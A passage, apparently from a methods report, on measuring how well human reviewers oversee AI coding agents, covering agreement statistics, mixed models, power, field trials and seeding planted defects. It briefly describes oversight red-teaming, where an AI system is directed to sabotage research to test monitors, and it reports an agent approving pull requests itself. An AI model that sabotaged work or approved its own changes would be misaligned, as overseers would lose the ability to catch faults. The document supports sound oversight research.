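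The other remedy is AC1, a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It keeps the form of kappa but sets Pe to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average approval rate of the two reviewers. As approvals become more common, this baseline falls, whereas kappa's rises. The table applies each measure to the two earlier sets and to two further invented pairs of reviewers:

| Two reviewers, 100 scenarios | Agreement | Kappa | Adjusted kappa | AC1 |
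|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mostly acceptable set | 94% | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| The evenly mixed set | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Each blocks 5 at random | about 90% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Each blocks 10, never the same ones | 80% | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The last row adapts an example by Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*. It shows the lowest possible agreement between two reviewers who each block 10 scenarios, yet AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke point out that AC1's baseline is the chance that two independent reviewers disagree. They argue against applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice.

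Supporters of AC1 object in turn to how kappa calculates chance agreement. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet considers it unacceptable to assume that people made all their decisions at random. The same paper cites a reply by Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is hard to reach on any measure when the items are nearly all alike. On this view, a low kappa correctly indicates that the scenarios differed little from one another.

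Simulations haven't settled the dispute. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) tested many such statistics on a million tables and rated AC1 well above kappa. But its benchmark was a coefficient that equals the adjusted kappa when there are two options, so measures that behave like that coefficient were bound to do well. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites evidence that AC1 often varies less from sample to sample when one answer dominates. It also stresses that "chance" agreement always comes from a model of how people would answer, not from direct observation.

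Blocks are the decisions that matter most in oversight, so an agreement statistic that stays high when reviewers never block the same scenario is a poor sole measure. Experimenters can avoid most of the argument over which statistic to use by publishing the underlying counts. Readers can then calculate the coefficient they prefer, or see how often a second reviewer supported a block.

### Agreement does not make a decision right

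Suppose that half the scenarios in the evenly mixed set are unacceptable, but both reviewers judge code mainly by whether its tests pass, so they make many of the same mistakes. Of the 47 scenarios they both approve, 17 contain silent defects. Of the 47 they both block, 17 are acceptable changes with an unrelated failing test. Of the six they disagree about, three are acceptable. Kappa is still 0.88, but on average each reviewer matches the reference answer in only 63 of 100 scenarios.

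In Yan's trial, nearly everyone who had to decide about the unrequested call to the airport approved it, contrary to the reference answer. Two participants picked at random would therefore agree about the call 82% of the time.

Experimenters can also measure reviewers' self-agreement by showing them some scenarios twice. Self-agreement puts an upper limit on accuracy. If a reviewer has a 90% chance of deciding correctly each time, the two decisions match 82% of the time, because both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. A reviewer with 82% self-agreement therefore can't be right more than 90% of the time on average, provided that the second decision is independent of the first. High self-agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because a reviewer can repeat the same mistake. Shi and colleagues make this point about their automated judge, which graded each piece of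 work three times.

When a reviewer judges the same code twice, the second judgment is rarely independent, because people remember what they decided. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reports that radiologists often wait at least a month before reading a case again. A memorable bug may need a longer gap, or a second version that uses different names and places the bug in an unrelated feature. If the gap is too long, standards may change, as may have happened when maintainers in METR's study rejected human patches that their projects had already merged.

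Agreement with a reference answer means little unless someone set that answer independently of the reviewers. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the weighted average kappa was 0.34 between the two original graders and 0.54 between each of them and the final grades. The second figure is higher partly because the person who set the final grades had seen the original graders' grades.

An answer key can also leave out the hard cases. Nepal and colleagues tested language models on the messages that both human coders had labelled the same way, which were 86% to 96% of the total, depending on the label. On the label for challenges, the chosen model reached a kappa of 0.85 against this key, far above the 0.34 between the two coders. The model may have been good at the task, but it was not tested on the messages that the coders had labelled differently.

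### Reviewers and scenarios are both samples

An experiment tests an oversight procedure on a sample of reviewers and scenarios, but a team that adopts the procedure will use it with its own developers on errors its agents have not made yet. A different sample of reviewers or scenarios could change the result, and an analysis that treats every decision as independent does not account for this variation. For example, if one reviewer made all 1,000 decisions in a study, such an analysis would produce a narrow confidence interval even though the study had examined only one person.

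Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several clinicians interpret the same set of patient images using two or more methods. Gallas (2022), in *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, a seminar for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says the analysis has to account for variation among readers and cases, and for correlations between their results. The FDA often recommends these studies for testing new technology. According to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, experts who are not among the readers commonly set the reference answers.

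Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, distinguish three kinds of conclusion. If the analysis treats both readers and cases as samples, the result applies to similar readers and similar cases. If it treats only the cases as a sample, the result applies to new cases read by the study's own readers, and if it treats only the readers as a sample, the result applies to new readers of the study's own cases. They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions that apply to both new readers and new cases.

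Their worked example uses a study in which five radiologists looked for a tear in the aorta on two kinds of magnetic resonance image from 114 patients. A future study with five readers would need 213 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve. A study with six readers would need 170, and with three readers even 2,000 would not be enough. Extra cases can't make up for too few readers, because they don't show how other readers would perform.

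Treating the readers as fixed considerably reduces the number of cases a study needs, but the study should then not claim to describe radiologists in general. An analyst can make the same mistake when resampling, which means estimating uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) criticises an approach that resamples only the cases, because it makes the standard errors too small. In an oversight experiment, the analyst needs to resample reviewers as well as scenarios.

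In the usual medical design, radiologists can read each case with every method. Oversight experiments can't copy this exactly because code reviewers need different scenarios under each procedure. *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (2023) covers incomplete designs of this kind, including some that give each reader a random batch of cases.

### A model with reviewers and scenarios

A mixed-effects logistic model can account for both samples at once. For decisions on unacceptable work, it is

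log[p / (1 − p)] = α + β(procedure) + γ(level) + δ(procedure × level) + u(reviewer) + v(scenario)

Here p is the probability that a particular reviewer blocks a particular scenario. The left side is the log-odds of a block, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1. If procedure A and the low consequence level serve as the starting point, the terms have these meanings:

- α is the log-odds of a block under procedure A at the low level, for an average reviewer and scenario.
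- β is the effect of using another procedure instead of A at the low level.
- γ is the effect of moving to a higher consequence level under A.
- δ is the interaction, the amount by which a procedure's effect at a higher level differs from its effect at the low level.
- u is how readily this reviewer blocks unacceptable work compared with the average reviewer.
- v is how readily people block this scenario compared with the average scenario.

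The model is "mixed" because it treats the Greek-letter terms as fixed values and u and v as random draws from two normal distributions. The analyst estimates the fixed values and the spread of each distribution.

An odds ratio describes a procedure's effect on this scale. A block rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 75% means odds of 3 to 1, so going from 60% to 75% doubles the odds. The same doubling raises a rate of 10% to only 18%, and a rate of 90% to only 95%. So a procedure with the same odds ratio at every consequence level can still prevent more misses per hundred unacceptable scenarios at some levels than at others. Published results should include the predicted block rate for each procedure and level, because teams need those rates to calculate costs.

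The basic model assumes that every reviewer gains equally, in log-odds, from a better procedure, but plan approval might help experienced developers and confuse beginners. The standard medical model in Hillis and Schartz includes a term for how each reader responds to each method. An oversight model needs a similar term for reviewers and another for scenarios, since some errors are visible in a plan and others only in a diff. Leaving these terms out makes the interval too narrow. They are hard to estimate when each reviewer makes only a few decisions under each procedure, so a preregistration should state which simpler model the analyst will use if the full one fails.

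If reviewers use several procedures, the model also needs terms for the order in which they used them. The analyst fits a similar model to decisions on acceptable work to compare false blocks.

### A sample-size example

Suppose that 36 reviewers each judge 36 scenarios, 12 with each of three procedures, and that six of every 12 are unacceptable. This gives 36 × 6 = 216 decisions on unacceptable work per procedure. The experimenters hope to detect an improvement in the block rate from 60% to 75%.

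If all the decisions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 216 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 216) = 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. A difference of 15 points is more than three times that, so the study looks large enough. But each consequence level has only 72 decisions per procedure, and the standard error there is 7.7 points.

Now suppose that the experimenters use separate groups of 12 reviewers instead. Each reviewer judges all 18 unacceptable scenarios with one procedure, which again gives 216 decisions per procedure. Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so each extra one adds less information. The usual correction divides the number of decisions by

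1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of decisions per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same reviewer. With m = 18 and ρ = 0.1, this is 2.7, so the 216 decisions are worth about 80 independent ones. The standard error rises to 7.3 points. A correlation of 0.1 sounds small, but around an average of 60% it means that reviewers' true block rates have a standard deviation of about 15 points.

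| Design | Decisions per procedure | Standard error | Chance of detecting 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All levels, treated as independent | 216 | 4.4 points | 92% |
| One level, treated as independent | 72 | 7.7 points | 49% |
| Separate groups, all levels | 216, worth 80 | 7.3 points | 54% |
| Separate groups, one level | 72, worth 48 | 9.4 points | 36% |

The top row is roughly right for a crossover design if all reviewers gain equally, because differences in general skill then cancel out. For a design with separate groups, it would badly overstate the study's chance of detecting an effect.

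With separate groups and the same scenarios, the experimenters would need about 23 reviewers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Adding scenarios instead of reviewers would not be enough, because that chance requires the equivalent of about 149 independent decisions. If decisions by the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1, 12 reviewers can provide the equivalent of at most 120, however many decisions each person makes.

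If one kind of reviewer varies more than others, it makes sense to recruit more of that kind. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* describes a study with 17 readers and 500 cases. Nine of the readers were resident radiologists because the researchers expected residents to differ most.

### What the approximation leaves out

The biggest omission is that a procedure may help with some scenarios and not with others. Suppose procedure B's advantage averages 15 points but has a standard deviation of 20 points across scenarios. The choice of 18 unacceptable scenarios then adds uncertainty of 20 / √18 = 4.7 points. Combined with the 4.4 points above, this raises the standard error to 6.5 points and lowers the chance of detecting the difference from 92% to about 64%. Within one consequence level, with only six unacceptable scenarios, the standard error is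 11.2 points. Experimenters can reduce the uncertainty from scenario choice only by adding scenarios, not by recruiting more reviewers.

The formula also does not account for carry-over, dropout, mistakes in the reference answers, or differences in how much each reviewer gains. If a tenth of the scenarios labelled "unacceptable" are actually fine, and the procedures do not differ on those, a true advantage of 15 points will be measured as 13.5.

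Simulation can include all of these. The experimenters work through the following steps:

1. Choose plausible values for every term in the model, using pilot data where possible.
2. Have a computer invent 36 reviewers and 36 scenarios with those properties and assign them exactly as the study plan requires.
3. Generate an "approve" or "block" for each decision, and remove some data to imitate dropout.
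4. Analyse the invented data with the planned model and record whether it finds the difference.
5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The share of runs that find the difference estimates the study's power.

With 1,000 runs and a true power of 80%, the estimated power has a standard error of only 1.3 percentage points. Experimenters should also run the simulation with no difference between the procedures. If the planned analysis finds a difference in 12% of those runs instead of the intended 5%, it overstates how informative the data are.

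A simulation's results depend on the values it assumes. A pilot with ten people gives a poor estimate of how much reviewers vary, and a worse one of how much a procedure's advantage varies between scenarios. It is therefore better to run the simulation with both optimistic and pessimistic values and choose a sample size that is large enough for both, or to acknowledge that the study can answer only the main question.

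### Testing several differences at once

Comparing three procedures in pairs at three consequence levels requires nine tests. If the procedures were all equal and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 37%. Adding false blocks and time as outcomes would bring the total to 27 tests and raise that chance to 75%. Because the tests share data, they are not independent, and the real figures are somewhat lower but still far above 5%.

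The simplest way to limit false alarms from multiple comparisons is to name one primary comparison in the preregistration. When several comparisons matter equally, experimenters can correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by that number and uses the result as the significance threshold for every test. Holm's method gives the same protection against any false alarm but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

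The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences that a study reports. With k tests, it finds the largest i for which the ith smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i / k, and treats that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. Suppose three comparisons have p-values of 0.004, 0.030 and 0.045. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni or Holm, but all three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Nepal and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg for each family of tests, which suits an exploratory search for patterns. Holm's stricter standard is more appropriate for a claim that one procedure is safer.

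Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small studies even less likely to detect real differences. In the example with 72 decisions per procedure at each level, a Bonferroni correction for nine tests reduces the chance of detecting a 15-point difference from about 50% to about 20%.

Showing that a procedure works better when the stakes are high requires testing the difference between its advantages at the high and low consequence levels, which the interaction terms in the model do. Researchers often draw this conclusion from a significant advantage at the high level and none at the low level, but the two estimates may hardly differ. The interaction test needs a lot of data. In the example, if a procedure gains 15 points at one level and nothing at another, the standard error of the difference is 10.9 points even with independent decisions, so the study would detect it only about 28% of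 the time.

### Showing that a procedure is no worse

A non-inferiority test, which checks that a new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a preset margin, usually needs far more data than a test for a large improvement. Suppose both procedures block 75% of unacceptable work and the margin is 5 percentage points. An 80% chance of showing non-inferiority then requires a standard error of about 1.8 points for the difference, or about 1,180 independent decisions per procedure. If each procedure has its own group of reviewers, each reviewer judges 18 unacceptable scenarios, and decisions by the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 177 reviewers.

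If the procedures' relative performance varied by 20 points between scenarios, as in the earlier example, the experimenters would need at least 126 unacceptable scenarios, however many reviewers they recruited. They could restrict their claim to the scenarios they tested, but a team wants to know how the procedures would handle errors that nobody has seen yet.

A non-significant difference does not show that two methods are equivalent, as the aortic imaging study in Hillis and Schartz illustrates. The average area under the curve was 0.941 for one kind of image and 0.897 for the other, and the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.0517). Its 95% interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.088, so if 0.05 is the smallest difference that matters, the first kind of image could still have an important advantage.

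The same interval does support the narrower claim that the first kind of image is non-inferior to the second. At worst, the first kind was 0.0004 lower, which is within almost any margin. The second kind could be 0.088 worse than the first, so it would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.05. To call the two equivalent, researchers would need an interval that stayed within the margin in both directions.

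Careless experimental work makes it easier to conclude that one procedure is no worse than another. Scenarios that are too easy, wrong reference answers and reviewers who ignore their assigned procedure all tend to make procedures look alike. These faults can therefore hide a real loss, whereas in a test for improvement they usually hide a real benefit. To detect this problem, experimenters can include a procedure that should clearly do badly, such as approving code after reading only the agent's summary. If the study can't distinguish that procedure from the others, it can't show that the new procedure is safe.

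Two procedures can also have nearly equal block rates while catching different errors. *A method for exploratory repeated-measures analysis applied to a breast-cancer screening study* (2012) reports a trial that compared two human readers with one reader using computer-aided detection. The two readers found 199 cancers and the single reader with the computer found 198, but only 170 cancers were found by both methods. Together the methods found 227, about 14% more than either alone. If two oversight procedures differed similarly in the errors they caught, a team might do better to use both for high-consequence changes than to choose the cheaper one. To find out whether they differ, the analyst has to compare block rates for each unacceptable scenario as well as the totals.

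## Field experiments and records of everyday use

Field studies follow developers on their own projects, where a missed defect can do real damage. The studies can run for months, long enough for people to settle into a procedure or grow tired of it, and bad work appears as often as the agents produce it. In a laboratory, reviewers know that no customer will suffer if they approve a bad change. They read unfamiliar code for an hour or two and usually see far more bad work than an agent normally produces.

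Field studies usually lack a reference answer for each decision. A company's records show that a reviewer approved a change and how long the approval took, but not whether the change deserved approval. Analysts therefore can't calculate H, the share of bad work that reviewers block, or F, the share of good work that they block.

### Meta's trials of AI-written patches

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Meta that turns a reviewer's comment into a suggested patch. For example, if a reviewer asks for a check that a setting exists, the tool writes the check, and the programmer who made the change can apply it with a click. In late 2024 Meta ran two randomised trials to test whether patches from GPT-4o slowed down code review. Each trial had a control group without patches.

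| Increase compared with no patches | Patches visible to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewers spent viewing the change | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Time in review, including waiting | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| Time from publication to closing | 3.0% | 0.3% |

The first trial ran from 17 October to 21 November. Viewing time and time in review both showed statistically significant increases, though the paper gives the increase in viewing time as 5.5% in its text and 6.7% in its table. Engineers said they felt they had to check any displayed patch before approving the change. Meta withdrew the tool and collapsed the patches, so reviewers saw one only if they opened it. In the second trial, which began on 22 November, none of the three increases was significant. Authors still applied patches for about 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, almost the same share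 as before.

The second trial does not rule out a slowdown in viewing time as large as the one in the first trial, because its p-value (0.66) implies a confidence interval from about 4% faster to 7% slower. The difference between the two trials' estimates is also just short of statistical significance. Collapsing the patches probably helped, given what engineers said about the first version, but the trials do not show that it removed the whole delay.

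Neither trial measured the quality of decisions. Reviewers in the first trial spent their extra time checking AI-written code, which may have caught some faults. In a separate test, GPT-4o's patch exactly matched the engineer's eventual fix in 59% of cases. Many of the others may also have been correct, but some were probably wrong. When the patches were collapsed, authors were mainly responsible for checking them, although reviewers could still read an applied patch in the next version of the change. An oversight experiment would need to count the faulty patches applied under each design.

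### Assigning changes, reviewers or teams

In a field experiment, the people in different groups work together, so one group's procedure can affect another group's results. How much this happens depends on what the experimenters assign at random.

| Unit of assignment | Advantage | How effects can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Many units, and each reviewer uses both procedures | Reviewers carry habits from one change to the next |
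| Reviewer | Each person keeps one procedure, as at work | Two reviewers of the same change may follow different procedures |
| Team | Most shared files and conversations stay within one group | Teams may still review each other's code |

Shared files are a particular problem with coding agents. If experimenters ask a developer to write standing rules, the developer may save them in the project's instruction file, where they also guide the agents of colleagues in the other group.

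Leakage usually makes procedures look more alike than they are. If the comparison group ends up using the new procedure for 30% of its changes, a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to about 7. But leakage can also make the new procedure look better than it is. If the new procedure doubles the time each review takes, colleagues in the comparison group may pick up the waiting changes, hurry through them and miss more defects.

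Assigning whole teams prevents much of this but gives less precise results, because people in the same team tend to work alike. Suppose 400 reviewers work in 40 teams of ten, and the correlation between teammates' average scores is 0.1. The correction for related decisions, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is 1.9, so the 400 reviewers give about as much precision as 210 independent ones. Choosing teams that rarely review each other's code helps, as does recording which procedure was actually used for each change. The main analysis should still compare the groups as originally assigned, since people who switch procedures may differ from those who don't.

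Maddila and colleagues do not state whether Meta randomised code changes, engineers or teams. If it randomised engineers but ran its statistical tests on individual changes, the p-values are too small, because one engineer's reviews are not independent of each other.

### Why a comparison group matters

After the two randomised trials, Meta gave newer models to all its engineers at once and watched for changes in review time. It found no slowdown, but the first period it monitored ran from 18 December to 14 January, when holidays affect how quickly people review, so the effect of the new model can't be separated from that of the season. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, gives the same warning about earlier before-and-after studies of AI tools. The two trials did not have this problem, because any holiday affected both groups.

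When randomisation is impossible, researchers can use difference-in-differences. They measure the change over time in a group that adopts something and subtract the change in a group that does not:

estimated effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

In this invented example, the outcome is the share of changes that reviewers approve without comment.

| | Before | After | Change |
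|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopt agents | 40% | 56% | +16 points |
| Projects without agents | 35% | 50% | +15 points |

The estimated effect is 1 point. Someone who studied only the adopting projects would have attributed all 16 points to the agents.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) tracked 669 developers in 103 software repositories before and after agents arrived, using 11 measures, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived, but the same happened in the comparison repositories. The clearest change that Awan attributes to agents was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Developers also tested somewhat more.

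This is good evidence that a project's own adoption of agents did not cause the decline in review. AI may still have contributed, because the comparison method subtracts anything that affected both groups. Developers in repositories without agent pull requests may have used AI tools privately or become used to AI-assisted reviews elsewhere. Whatever the cause, reviews became less detailed in both groups, which matters to a team that relies on them.

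The method assumes that, without agents, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the groups followed parallel trends before the agents were introduced, but that can't rule out the effects of something else that happened at the same time. For example, a team might adopt an agent and relax its review rules in the same week.

Staggered adoption can also distort estimates of AI's effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their merged pull requests with AI. Developers began using AI in different months, so early adopters, whose output was still rising, partly served as the comparison for later ones. The basic model estimated that adoption raised a developer's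 output by about 42%. The estimate fell to 22% when developers were compared only within the same calendar month, and to 14%, no longer clearly different from zero, when the comparison group included only developers who had not yet adopted AI.

A rollout of a new oversight procedure has the same problem, because a team that switched in January may still be learning in March. The company could avoid much of the uncertainty by randomizing the order in which teams switch. Every team would eventually get the new procedure, and those still waiting would be a fair comparison group.

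### What counts as a review

At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Human reviewers also commented less often on the pull requests they still reviewed. Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21% of the total, while approvals without any comment stayed at around half. The share of human-reviewed pull requests without a comment therefore rose from about 56% to about 69%. These trends come from a single company with no comparison company, so part of the decline may reflect the wider shift that Awan found.

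In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only by other agents, and 15.9% had a person take part in the review. The low rate of human participation partly reflects which repositories receive agents' work. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's.

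The two studies count reviews differently, so their percentages are not comparable:

| What happens | He and colleagues | Duma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Someone approves without a comment | Human review | No review |
| Someone writes only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") | Human review with a comment | Human review |
| Someone reads the code and leaves no trace | No review | No review |

He and colleagues' final figure for human review would have been about 21% instead of 68% if they had required a comment, as Duma and colleagues do. Neither rule shows whether someone evaluated the code, because a person may read it carefully and approve it without commenting, or write "lgtm" after a glance.

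Duma and colleagues classified 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests as instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests in the same repositories. These instructions are not evaluations, so counting every human comment as scrutiny would overstate how much scrutiny agents' work receives.

Agents could also reduce human review in a repository that treats their pull requests the same as others. Their pull requests take reviewers' time, which may leave less for everyone's code. Human review could then fall equally for both kinds of pull request, and comparing them would show no difference. The company records fit this explanation. After the request to double output, human review had fallen overall, but pull requests labelled as AI-authored were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same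 month.

### Why an approval is weak evidence of evaluation

An approval shows that someone, or something using that person's account, pressed a button. At the financial technology startup mentioned earlier, an agent sometimes did this. Late in the period that He and colleagues studied, the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically. Analysts need to find out which accounts and programs can create approvals before using them as data.

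In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that approval means nothing if the person doesn't understand what they approved. They quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They propose that independent auditors select a piece of AI research work and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI. If those people can't explain it, development of that work stops.

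Experimenters could use a shorter version as a measure by picking a random sample of approvals soon after the decision and asking each reviewer what the change does and what it could break. Graders who don't know which procedure the reviewer used would then score the answers. The scores would measure understanding, which is only part of detection, because a reviewer can explain a change correctly and still miss its defect. People also take more care when they expect questions. Bodkin and colleagues count that as a benefit of audits, but in an experiment it means audited reviews may be better than ordinary ones. Every procedure being compared therefore needs the same chance of an audit.

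### Longer delays and closer reading

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied the effects of AI coding tools across many companies. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, they found that the average time to review and merge a pull request rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers' comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the proportion of employees doing reviews rose by 14%. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, says a preliminary version of the study covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies.

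The longer delay could mean that reviewers read more closely, that code waits longer before anyone opens it, or that authors need more time for corrections. Pull requests also received more comments, which suggests that waiting does not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect when they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. Those labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and received about 9% more comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision. The company chose which pull requests to label, so the labelled ones may have been more complex in ways the analysis could not adjust for.

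Awan's finding that reviews became faster seems to contradict Chen and Stratton's Harvard result. Awan studied public repositories, whereas Chen and Stratton studied companies, where someone usually has to review a change before it is merged. One possible explanation is that overloaded reviewers in public projects approve changes quickly, while changes at overloaded companies wait in a queue. Unlike Meta's viewing times, neither result shows how long anyone spent reading.

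### Hypotheses from interviews and surveys

Interviews and surveys can suggest where reviewers' attention weakens. *Let the Agent Do It?* combined interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Among those who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% believed that they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. People could choose more than one answer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Reports like these can become hypotheses for experiments:

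| What developers report | Hypothesis | What the experimenters vary |
|---|---|---|
| 33.6% have become less careful about requests over time | People check requests more closely early in a session than late | When the same bad request appears |
| 63.6% look harder at unexpected requests | People miss more overreach when it resembles the task | Whether the steps before it are related |
| Some pay less attention when the agent works in a sandbox (an isolated environment) | Mentioning the sandbox makes people miss actions that reach outside it | Whether people know about the sandbox |
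| People who inspect diffs less often approve risky actions without close review | Having to open the diff reduces misses | Whether the tool requires it |

The first hypothesis goes beyond the evidence. The survey question was about change over time in general, which probably means weeks or months rather than the hours of one session. Attention falls within half an hour in some monitoring tasks, but permission prompts arrive irregularly and may not have the same effect.

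To test the hypothesis, experimenters could give everyone a session of 60 requests and randomly place the same bad request at position 5 or 55. Detecting a drop from 75% to 60% would take about 150 people per position, as in the earlier sample-size example. The fixed length matters because, in everyday use, only unusually long sessions reach a fifty-fifth request, and the people in them may differ from those who stop after ten.

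Interviews and surveys can't establish how people behave. Someone who approves a prompt without reading it may not remember doing so, and many people would rather describe themselves as careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 73% of survey respondents said they fully understood what agents do, while almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. The two groups may have differed, but follow-up questions in an interview can also reveal gaps in understanding that a tick-box answer would miss.

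Surveys also can't show what causes what. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Knowing about such problems is unlikely to make people careless. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also grow tired of approval prompts, although the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. An experiment could show a random half of developers an account of a real incident and then count the bad requests each group approves.

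The percentages also don't describe developers in general. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recruited volunteers through social media, referrals and a paid research platform, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and other suspect responses. That screening was sensible, but the remaining respondents were all people willing to complete a long survey about agents.

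### Planting known defects in live review

Experimenters can obtain reference answers in the field by adding changes with known defects to reviewers' normal work, a method called seeding. Evans and colleagues did this with mammograms, as described earlier. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and others called oversight red-teaming, in which an organisation directs an AI system to sabotage its research and checks whether its oversight catches the sabotage. They note that this proposal focuses on automated oversight and doesn't test what the people involved understand.

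Seeding in code review could work like this:

1. The organisation tells reviewers that some changes in the coming months will contain planted defects, but not which ones, and asks for their consent.
2. Someone outside the review team takes a real change by an agent, adds a defect, and confirms with a hidden test that the defect is there.
3. A control that reviewers can't override stops the seeded change from merging, whatever they decide.
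4. The reviewer makes a decision under the randomly assigned procedure.
5. The experimenters reveal the defect straight afterwards and delete the seeded change.

A large company could compare two procedures fairly quickly. With 10,000 changes a month and one seeded change in every 200, it would collect 50 decisions a month. If each procedure needs about 150 independent decisions, as before, the comparison would take six months. If 1% of the company's changes are already bad, seeding would raise that to about 1.5%, which is still close to normal work.

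Seeds also help estimate how many real defects get through. Suppose reviewers block 60% of the seeded changes and, over the same period, block 30 changes with natural defects. If natural defects are as easy to catch as seeded ones, there were about 30 / 0.6 = 50 changes with natural defects, and 20 got through. If reviewers catch only 40% of natural defects, there were 75, and 45 got through. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how realistic the seeds are.

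Seeding flawed changes measures only how often reviewers miss them. To estimate how often reviewers wrongly block changes, experimenters need a second group of people to re-examine a random sample of the ordinary changes that reviewers refused.

The main safety risk is that a seeded defect spreads beyond the experiment. A colleague might copy the code before experimenters reveal the defect, or another agent might read the branch and reuse it. Experimenters should keep seeds away from real passwords, customer data and production systems, and have someone monitor every seed until it is removed. These limits rule out realistic tests of the most harmful errors. For example, a command that deletes a production database is safe to seed only if it can't reach the database, and a reviewer may notice that it can't. Laboratory studies remain a safer source of evidence about such errors.

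Seeding raises an ethical problem because it deceives people at work. General consent reduces the deception but may make reviewers more suspicious of everything, which would raise H above its everyday level. Employees may also find it hard to refuse consent. Managers should not see individual results, because a reviewer who fears for their job will block anything doubtful. Volunteers on open-source projects have not agreed to take part, and seeding takes up their time, so experimenters should seed a project only with its maintainers' permission.

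Some organisations can run these experiments without planting defects. When an agent's change fails a hidden test, they can withhold the result until the reviewer has decided. The defect is natural, and the test still prevents the merge. This method covers only defects that tests can find, so it leaves out many silent ones.

### Laboratory and field results side by side

Few laboratory and field studies measure the same thing, but both have examined how people review AI-written code. In the eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model but, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*, did not review it more thoroughly overall. He and colleagues found a similar pattern in company records, where reviews of AI-authored pull requests were longer but had no more rounds of revision. Those reviews also contained more comments,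 whereas Butler and colleagues found that an AI label on identical code did not change the number of comments. The extra comments may therefore have been a response to the code rather than the label.

Approval rates alone don't show how carefully people review an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. In Yan's trial of everyday errands, people who had to decide on every action approved about 73%, but 39% of the actions in that trial were overreach. Yan's participants approved 94% of acceptable actions and 40% of bad ones. If Claude Code users did the same, their overall approval rate would be 93% when about 2% of requests were bad. The two overall rates are therefore compatible with equally careful review, but also with Claude Code users approving nearly everything unread. Only reference answers could distinguish between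 these explanations.

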